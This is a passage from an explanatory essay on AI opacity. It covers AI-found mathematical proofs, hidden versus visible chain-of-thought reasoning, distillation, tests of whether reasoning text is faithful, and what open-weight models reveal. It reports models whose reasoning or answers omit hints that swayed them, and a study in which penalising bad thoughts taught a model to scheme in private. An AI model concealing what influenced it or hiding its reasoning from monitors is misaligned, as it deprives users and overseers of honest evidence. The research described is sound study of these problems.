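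Five pages can still be very difficult, but a specialist can go through them with colleagues and find the key step, which is hopeless with a list of a thousand cases. The paper need not include how Claude came up with the construction, and papers by human mathematicians often leave that out too. In the terms that Górski applies to judges, a proof belongs to the context of justification. Even if the model that found it is completely opaque, readers have what they need to judge the result.

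### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, announced it on social media and invited others to sign. The declaration came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

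The Chinese news report *25 Fields medallists issue a joint warning* (Yicai, 2026) sets out the argument in detail. The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as only a means to conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. When someone solves a famous problem, she has usually found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the solution until it fits into a student textbook, and some of the ideas become widely used tools decades or even centuries later.

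This proxy worked because people could rarely solve a hard problem without understanding something new. The four-colour proof was already a partial exception. If AI companies now produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems may be a poor measure of how much mathematicians understand. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without explaining what is new or citing earlier work. The Yang–Mills committee later made a similar complaint about credit.

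The medallists are also worried about students. Teachers set problems mainly to develop the abilities students will need for research, and a ready answer removes the reason to struggle. The news site iNews24 (2026) asked Korean mathematicians about the declaration. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, said that a model gives beginners one easy answer to a problem with several solutions, so they miss the chance to see it from different sides. Sang-il Oum, who leads a research group on discrete mathematics, said that a growing number of papers come from people who use a language model to settle a small question without understanding the mathematics, and that he finds many of these papers very unpleasant to read.

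Mathematicians can still look for a better solution after one has been found, so the harm depends on what they do next. Few may want to spend years understanding a result if a company has already received the credit. But a proof can also attract people to a subject because they know their effort will produce results.

Not all mathematicians agree with the declaration, though it had over 7,000 signatures within a week. Tim Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, publicly explained why he didn't sign. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved, spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than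 any individual can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many mathematicians working together. Nguyen works for one of the companies that the medallists criticise, but his example is a good one. It also supports part of their case, because this work needs people with the training and time to do it.

Another reply is that an AI proof need not be long or obscure. The invariant subspace paper is short, and a reader who gets stuck can ask a language model for an example, a second proof of a difficult step, or the place where the argument uses a particular assumption. Leela Zero gave Go players a similar opportunity. A mathematician also has an advantage over someone who asks a bank's chatbot to explain a refusal. The model's explanation is about the proof, not the model's own workings, so she can check it against the proof and reject it if it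 is wrong.

It is too early to say whether mathematicians are learning much in this way. There seems to be no study of them comparable to the ones on Go, where researchers could grade millions of moves. A new method in mathematics also takes longer to show its value than a new opening in Go or chess. A good sign would be papers in which mathematicians use an idea from one of these proofs to solve a different problem.

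### Understanding in the empirical sciences

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They were especially concerned about scientists who don't notice this happening. A researcher with an accurate model may overestimate how well she understands a phenomenon. She may think she is considering every plausible hypothesis when she is considering only those her AI tools can test. She may also regard the tools as neutral, although they reflect the data and choices of the people who made them. If many laboratories rely on the same tools, Messeri and Crockett expect a "monoculture", in which some questions and methods crowd out the rest and everyone is vulnerable to the same errors.

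Their article offers an argument without measurements, but what happened in Go fits part of it. Professionals came to judge quality by a single measure, the program's estimate of the chance of winning, and their openings converged within a few years. This did little harm in Go, because the new openings were better and anyone could test an alternative in the next game. The same convergence could do more harm in medicine or economics, where a neglected hypothesis may be true and may take years to test.

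People can check answers in games and mathematics in ways they can't check most claims about the world. The rules of Go are complete, and a program that always wins must be playing well. But winning doesn't establish that each move is the best one, and Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that programs like AlphaZero can fail in positions designed to fool them. A formal proof leaves no such gap if it proves the intended statement. An empirical claim, such as that a molecule will kill a certain bacterium, doesn't follow from fixed rules or logic, so scientists have to test it, and their tests cover only some of the conditions in which people will rely on it.

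Understanding therefore has a practical use in science that it lacks in a finished proof. A theorem about Hilbert spaces holds in every Hilbert space, whether or not anyone understands why. But the pneumonia model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma was accurate only while hospitals gave them intensive care, so using it safely required knowing why they survived.

An explanation can also extend a discovery. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Felix Wong and colleagues trained neural networks on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds, then used the networks to search millions of others for new antibiotics. They also had a program identify which part of each promising molecule accounted for the prediction. These parts pointed to a class of compounds with a shared structure, and laboratory tests confirmed that some compounds in this class killed bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.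 The explanations were only hypotheses until the tests, and a network can be right about a molecule for the wrong reason. But a shared structure, unlike a ranked list of molecules, gives chemists something they can vary and test.

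## Hidden reasoning in OpenAI's o1, visible reasoning in DeepSeek's R1

Some experts can check a model's output themselves, as a mathematician can with a proof or a chemist with a molecule. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have only its answer and whatever the company shows them of how the model reached it. Since September 2024, leading AI companies have trained models to write long notes for themselves before answering. OpenAI's o1 made the practice famous, but OpenAI hid the notes. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, and showed its notes to everyone.

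### How a model writes its way to an answer

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore build on what it has already written, much as a person does long division on paper. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude has to find the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. Its notes contain these lines:

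- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, and the last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many runs through the model's layers. Without these notes, the model would have to do all three divisions in the single run that produces the answer.

Researchers found in 2022 that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before a model's answer raised scores on some mathematics tests by as much as 340 percent, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) recounts. OpenAI went further and used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a good chain of thought. In such training, a model typically attempts a problem many times, and the training process adjusts its weights to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning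 to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. It solved 74 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

A chain of thought looks like an explanation because it is in ordinary language, comes before the answer and reads like a person working through a problem. The answer also partly depends on it, since the model calculates each word from the words before it. But if training rewards correct answers, it favours text that leads to them, whether or not that text mentions everything that influenced the model. The text also doesn't show the calculations inside the network that produce each word. So a chain of thought could help the model reach a correct answer without faithfully explaining to a reader how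 it did so.

### OpenAI's reasons and DeepSeek's choice

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it explained why users would see only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. The company hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. It wrote that the model had to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form" for this to work, so the company could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to read. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

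The programmer Simon Willison objected the same day. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), he pointed out that developers had to pay for reasoning text they couldn't read. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on that text. He wrote that hiding how the model had handled a complex request was a big step backwards for someone who builds software on language models.

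DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its full chain of thought visible to users. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* gave this as one reason for R1's success, along with its price and the surprise that a Chinese company had made it. The chain of thought began with an interpretation of the user's request and a plan for the response. Users could spot a misunderstanding there and rephrase the question without knowing the subject or trusting the rest of the text.

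OpenAI soon offered fuller summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning, telling TechRadar that understanding how a model reasons helps people make informed decisions and builds trust. It kept the raw text hidden because it was "hard to understand". Instead, the model reviewed the text, removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and could translate the result into the user's language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes users who were disappointed that they still couldn't see the real chain of thought, but describes the change as a big improvement.

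### What users can see in late 2026

Anthropic has come to show less of its models' reasoning, although R1's popularity suggested a move towards showing more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full reasoning text, but Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). For newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary, and no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries. Anthropic says the purpose of summarising is "preventing misuse", and several of its models may refuse if asked to reveal their reasoning in the answer.

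OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, likewise says that developers pay for the reasoning text but cannot see it. OpenAI keeps the text encrypted so that the model can use it again later in a conversation. Developers can still request a summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to instructions from Vercel, a hosting company. Google also shows users summaries, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

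Chinese developers have generally been more open, partly because many of them release their models' weights. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can read everything it writes. In the March 2026 study *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a researcher could collect reasoning text from recent models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and other Chinese companies. But the difference is not simply between countries, since OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the model's raw reasoning text, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer this.

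### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

The main commercial reason for hiding a chain of thought is to make *distillation* harder. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The chain of thought can be more useful for this training than the answer. For example, a model can learn little from being told that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, but if it is also trained on the three divisions that lead to 21, it can learn a method that works for any two whole numbers.

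In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate research technique but describes these campaigns as malicious. The companies allegedly violated the terms of use by extracting billions of pieces of text from the models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies list extracting reasoning text among the advanced tactics and accuse MiniMax of using it to improve its M2 model.

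The advisory is less convincing about R1 itself. It accuses DeepSeek of training R1 and another model, V3, on the outputs of twelve American models, but several of these, including GPT-5, came out months after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions. The list doesn't include o1, which fits OpenAI's view that hiding the text protects it, though DeepSeek may also have worked out the method itself.

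US security agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that companies would do this without telling the user. When a company withholds its reasoning text, users at least know that something is missing. If it secretly changes answers, a researcher or business whose heavy use looks suspicious could get worse answers without being able to find out. The advice covers only suspected distillation, but users can't check how often the suspicion is wrong.

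### Whether companies should show the text

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argued in June 2025 that the technical choice to hide the chain of thought is also a decision about whether AI should be interpretable to the people who depend on it and to outside auditors. Lawyers, doctors and programmers increasingly use these models for work with serious consequences. Unless a model is open-weight, they cannot study its internal workings, so the written reasoning may be the only evidence they could have of how it reached an answer. Someone who receives a summary also can't tell what it leaves out, because only the company has the original.

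Some of the reasons against showing the full chain of thought are good. In OpenAI research reported by The Decoder (*Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*), penalising a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them. If the public could read every chain of thought, a company would get complaints about rude, biased or alarming passages and be tempted to train them away. That would make the text more pleasant to read but less useful as evidence. Publishing a summary instead avoids this, since the company can make the summary presentable and leave the original alone.

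However, the risk comes from training on readers' complaints, and a company could show the text while promising not to train it to please anyone. It could also give the raw text to people who are less likely to be upset by it. The essay proposes full access for safety researchers and for businesses that use AI in critical applications, along with records that regulators can audit, rather than asking every company to follow DeepSeek. This resembles the Court of Justice's decision on trade secrets in CK's case, under which an authority or a court may see material that the company can withhold from the applicant.

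Fear of distillation is a stronger reason for withholding the reasoning text from ordinary account holders than for withholding it from an auditor, who can sign a confidentiality agreement and needs thousands of examples at most, not billions of words. In both cases, withholding the text protects the company's investment and does nothing for the user, who pays for it.

How much users lose when a model's reasoning text is hidden depends on whether the text would have shown why the model gave its answer, and whether reading it would have helped them judge that answer more accurately.

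### Testing the text with hints

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought include what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Suppose a model chooses C at first, but chooses A when the question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. The remark very probably caused the change. If the chain of thought contains scientific reasons for A but no mention of the professor, it has left out a cause of the answer.

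The researchers used six types of hint, from a user's own guess to a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they had another model check whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and R1's in 39 percent, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of the experiment. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that a chain is complete.

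The test may understate how well chains of thought reflect a model's reasoning on harder problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, but it may need to write out several steps to solve a difficult equation. Anthropic researchers had earlier tested whether answers depended on the written steps by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

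Models trained on chains of thought seem to improve on older ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned influences of this kind significantly more often than models without such training. Young's study then repeated the hint test on twelve mostly newer models, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the text acknowledged the hint 70 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

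These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and he counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same texts raised the average across all twelve models from 70 to 83 percent. Newer models may be more faithful, but a large part of the apparent progress since 2025 could come from how researchers measure it.

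How often the text acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. It acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79 percent of cases, but an expert's opinion in only 54 percent and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 36 percent. The last two are much more like ordinary conversation, where a user might mention what her doctor thinks or what the chatbot told her yesterday.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer by searching both for words connected with the hint. This method is cruder, but the differences are too large to be an accident of the method:

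| Model | Reasoning text mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 98% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94% | 9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 80% |
| Average of all twelve | 88% | 29% |

Young suspects that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers. A more innocent explanation may be that the prompt asked only for an answer, not for how the model reached it. Either way, someone who saw only gpt-oss-120b's final answers would never have learned about the hint, though its reasoning usually mentioned it. This is the best evidence that hiding the reasoning deprives people of information. A summary might keep or drop the acknowledgement, and outsiders can't test this on the current Claude or GPT models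 because they can't get the original reasoning.

A chain of thought can also fail to show how reliable it is. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, the program told them apart 95 percent of the time. A program that had only the text did so 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the models rated their own confidence out of five, they averaged 4.55 for incorrect chains and 4.87 for correct ones. For R1, the prediction from internal numbers was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers could not use this signal to correct the errors, but it could in principle warn users about doubtful answers that the text presents confidently.

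### Whether readers judge answers better

Even a faithful chain of thought helps only if people can use it. Palod and colleagues showed high school graduates R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. Each participant saw the answers in one of five forms and earned a bonus for correctly judging whether they were right.

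| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. But in their study, people who read R1's full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides clearly increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. With just 25 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

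Participants rated R1's full reasoning as the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, which supports OpenAI's claim that raw text is hard to follow. But when they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 percent of the answers and were right about 67 percent of them. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 percent and were right about 56 percent. Confused text may be a useful sign that the model was struggling, which a tidy summary could remove.

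A larger experiment found a clearer drawback to showing reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire with advice from a Google model. In the second half, participants also saw how well each candidate's personality suited the job. They knew the model didn't have this information, so they should have relied more on their own judgement. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77 percent of the time, while those who saw a short or long version of its reasoning agreed 81 or 82 percent of the time. The extra information improved accuracy by 18 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16 and 15 points for the others. These losses are small, and participants read condensed reasoning rather than the raw text. But the losses occurred even though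 everyone had made a decision before seeing the advice and knew what the model was missing.

People are also poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction or an invented detail, about two thirds of readers reported an error. When they had removed an essential step, only 39 percent did. Sixteen percent reported an error in reasoning that had none. Readers mostly trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its verdict, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice errors. The hint experiments also found omissions, which would be even harder to notice, because an argument can be complete without mentioning that the model followed a professor's opinion.

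Making the text easier to read may not solve this. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. Participants preferred solutions organised as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but plain step-by-step text helped them more in finding the errors. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display R1-style reasoning as diagrams, most people trusted the model more because they felt they understood it, though some grew more doubtful after seeing it check itself repeatedly. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites another experiment in which people rated a system more highly without performing better. Companies that choose a format by asking users what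 they like may choose one that makes errors harder to find.

### What a user gains from seeing it

Visible reasoning helps a user most when she can check it against something else. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, a lawyer can look up a case that the model cites, and a programmer can run the code. The reasoning then works as a justification that the user can test, whether or not the model really found its answer that way. She can also see whether the model understood her question, as R1's early users did.

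The text is less useful to someone who wants to know what caused a decision about her. If a lender's model writes that it marked an applicant down for her foreign birthplace, she has strong evidence for a complaint. If the text doesn't mention her birthplace, that should reassure her only a little. Suppose birthplace influences 30 of every 100 refusals, and the text never mentions it when it had no influence. If the text mentions the influence 39 percent of the time, as R1's did with Anthropic's hints, about 12 applicants will read about it. Of the other 88, 18 were also marked down for their birthplace, so an applicant who finds no mention of it still has about a 20 percent chance of having been marked down for it, compared with 30 percent before she read the text. At the 70 percent average in Young's test, her chance would be about 11 percent.

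An auditor could do much more than an applicant with the same texts. By also testing the model on altered applications, as an expert in a discrimination case might, the auditor could check whether the reasoning mentions what changed the decision. The applicant has only the text about her own refusal. It may give her grounds to contest the decision, but she would be wrong to accept the refusal because the reasoning sounds fair.

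## What open-weight models show, and what they do not

An auditor who wants to study a closed model needs the company's permission. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it on their own machines, read its full chain of thought and examine the calculations behind each word. Supporters therefore often present open models as the answer to opacity. Ai2, an American research institute, argues in *Open by design* (2026) that without model weights, training data and methods, researchers "are left studying a black box." But most companies that call their models open publish only the weights.

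### Three degrees of openness

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. People can send it questions through a service, but the weights stay with the company and its partners.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, which made the model "available for independent deployment", according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

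Olmo 3 is a fully open model. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the release of its weights, training data and code, along with versions of the model saved at each stage of training. The paper also names the Swiss model Apertus as fully open.

| What an outsider can do | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Answers, summaries of the reasoning, and whatever documents the company publishes | Also the weights, the internal calculations and the full chain of thought | Also the training data, the code and earlier versions of the model |
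| Reproduce | Answers, until the company changes the model | Answers, for as long as someone keeps a copy | Answers and, with enough hardware, the training itself |
| Alter | Instructions and a few settings | The weights, including any trained-in refusals | The weights, or the data and method before training again |
| Keep after the company withdraws it | Nothing | A working model | A working model and the means to build its successor |

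An open-weight model no longer has to be much weaker than a closed one. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Fully open models are much further behind. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, while Kimi has about 3 trillion, and Ai2 compares Olmo with open-weight models of similar size. So the models outsiders can study most thoroughly are not the ones most people use.

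### What outsiders have found inside open models

In dozens of American copyright lawsuits, authors and AI companies disagree about whether a language model contains copies of the books it learned from. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested this on 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They took a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

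The probability of a passage is the product of its 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. If the model has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

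Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire Harry Potter book. Both sides' usual accounts are therefore wrong, because the model contains more than the general statistical patterns that companies describe but is not simply a machine for copying books.

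Because the researchers had the weights, they could compute the probability of a passage in a single run. Through a chat service, they would have had to send the same 50 tokens about a thousand times to see a continuation with a probability of 0.1 percent once, and the company could have blocked them. The method can provide strong evidence that a book was in the training data, but a negative result doesn't prove that the company left the book out, because a model may have been trained on a book without memorising it.

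Other researchers have looked for political bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a program that describes the internal activity of two different models using a shared set of patterns, or features. A feature that occurs in only one model points to a difference between them, so researchers don't have to guess the difference in advance. The researchers found features for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. To measure how these features affect answers, they wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and press freedom in China, then rated how far the answers followed the government's positions and censored the subject. Only someone with the weights can find such a feature and turn it up or down, but 30 questions about China can't show what else the feature does.

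*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested whether censored Chinese models lack the facts or withhold them. The researchers asked 90 questions on censored topics and took the correct facts from an uncensored model. The Chinese models often refused, changed the subject or made false claims, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers, it detected the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could. The researchers also used two Qwen3 models to develop techniques for getting honest answers, and the strongest of these also worked on larger models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

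A user could ask a model to judge its own answers through an ordinary chat service, without having its weights, but she might be testing a filter that the company has placed around the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, a 2026 study that used questions about company reports, illustrates the problem. It recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese companies. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Three models from other Chinese companies refused nothing, but the researchers had reached them through intermediaries, which can hide the effect of a company's own filter. A user who runs the weights herself knows that no outside filter is involved.

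### What the weights leave out

These studies showed what a model had stored and which subjects it distorted, but not why it had reached a decision about a particular person. If a lender used Kimi K3.1 Pro to assess loan applications, a refused applicant could not learn the reason by reading the model's 3 trillion weights, and the same would be true of a smaller network.

An expert could test altered versions of her application on the same model without Moonshot's help, and tell her in plain language which facts had mattered. But he would still need the lender's records of how it had set up the model. So open weights can help her get an explanation, but someone has to pay an expert to produce it.

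The weights also don't include the training data. If the expert finds that the model marks down people with foreign birthplaces, he may want to know whether it learned this from old lending records, from newspaper articles or from later training by the company. He can't look that up in Kimi's weights, but with a fully open model he can at least search the data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool Ai2 built to compare an answer from an Olmo model with everything the model was trained on. For one version, that was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading them all for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The tool can then find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part of the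 index left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It discards those that are short or made of common words, keeping about one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length. In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The user could click on the highlighted words to see a document that contained them, and follow a link to the web page it came from.

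A lay person can use this, which is rare among methods for studying language models. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The web page about the Space Needle may be wrong, and the model might have written the same sentence without having been trained on that page.

The tool also misses anything the model has rephrased. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an answer about the singer Celine Dion produces two separate matches, "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The tool always reports the longest match it finds, so apparently no training document contains the whole sentence. The model put it together from what it had learned, and the matches can't show how. Computer code poses a similar problem because programmers can rename its parts without changing what it does. According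 to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15, because each new name breaks a match into short fragments that many documents share.

A better way to find out whether some part of the data caused a behaviour is to remove that part, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is only possible with a fully open model, and until recently it was too expensive for most universities even then. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five small models for this kind of research. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the main training of the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight specialised chips, and that of the largest about a week on 16 such machines. Ai2 also published 1,707 versions saved during training, so researchers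 can try to find when a model acquired an ability or a bias.

What researchers learn this way may not hold for much larger models. Ai2 could predict the largest Olmicro model's average test score to within 0.3 points from the four smaller ones, but that largest model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi. An average score is also easier to predict than whether a model will have a particular prejudice.

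### Open developers and the Transparency Index

One might expect a company that publishes its weights to also disclose more about its data, testing and use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and publishing the weights earns one point. The latest edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies but not Moonshot or Ai2 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

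| Companies whose main model is open-weight | Score | Companies whose main model is closed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, open developers average 50 and closed ones about 35. But IBM accounts for most of this difference, and without it the open average falls to 39. The median is lower for the open developers, at 32 compared with 37. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. With so few companies, even the correlation is weak evidence.

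The largest gaps in disclosure concern things that the weights reveal little about. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed how much data they had used, but not its mix of languages or subjects, and they gave no outsider access to it. IBM was the only company that released code with which others could train and run its model. A company's customers may explain how much it discloses better than its openness does, since the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which ask about the data and risks before they buy. Lawsuits discourage disclosure, because a company that admits to training on particular books gives their authors evidence. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a model which has memorised a book might itself count as an infringing copy, a question that becomes more pressing when the company distributes the model to the public.

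The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the researchers made the test harder by replacing or revising all but nine of their criteria. Some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Critics also object that companies use the word "open" too loosely. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out that most so-called open-source models come with weights but without the data or training process. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases against the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. None provided the information about training data that the standard requires. The difference matters because programmers can read the source code of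 ordinary open-source software and rebuild the program from it. A model's weights are more like the finished program, which hardly anyone can read even though anyone can run it.

### Dependence on a supplier and dependence on answers

Open weights are more useful against the last step in Zittrain's argument, that people who can't manage without a system come under the control of the company that runs it. A hospital that keeps a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers doesn't have to accept a higher price or an overnight change, and the model will still work if Moonshot goes bankrupt or a government blocks its service. Customers without servers also benefit, because several companies can offer the same open-weight model. When DeepSeek more than doubled some of its list prices in August 2026, according to Mozilla, a customer using one of its open-weight models could look for another company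 to host it.

This independence requires a lot of hardware for the largest models. Three trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at half a byte each, more than the combined memory of 90 ordinary laptops. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In its survey of developers, open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' abilities.

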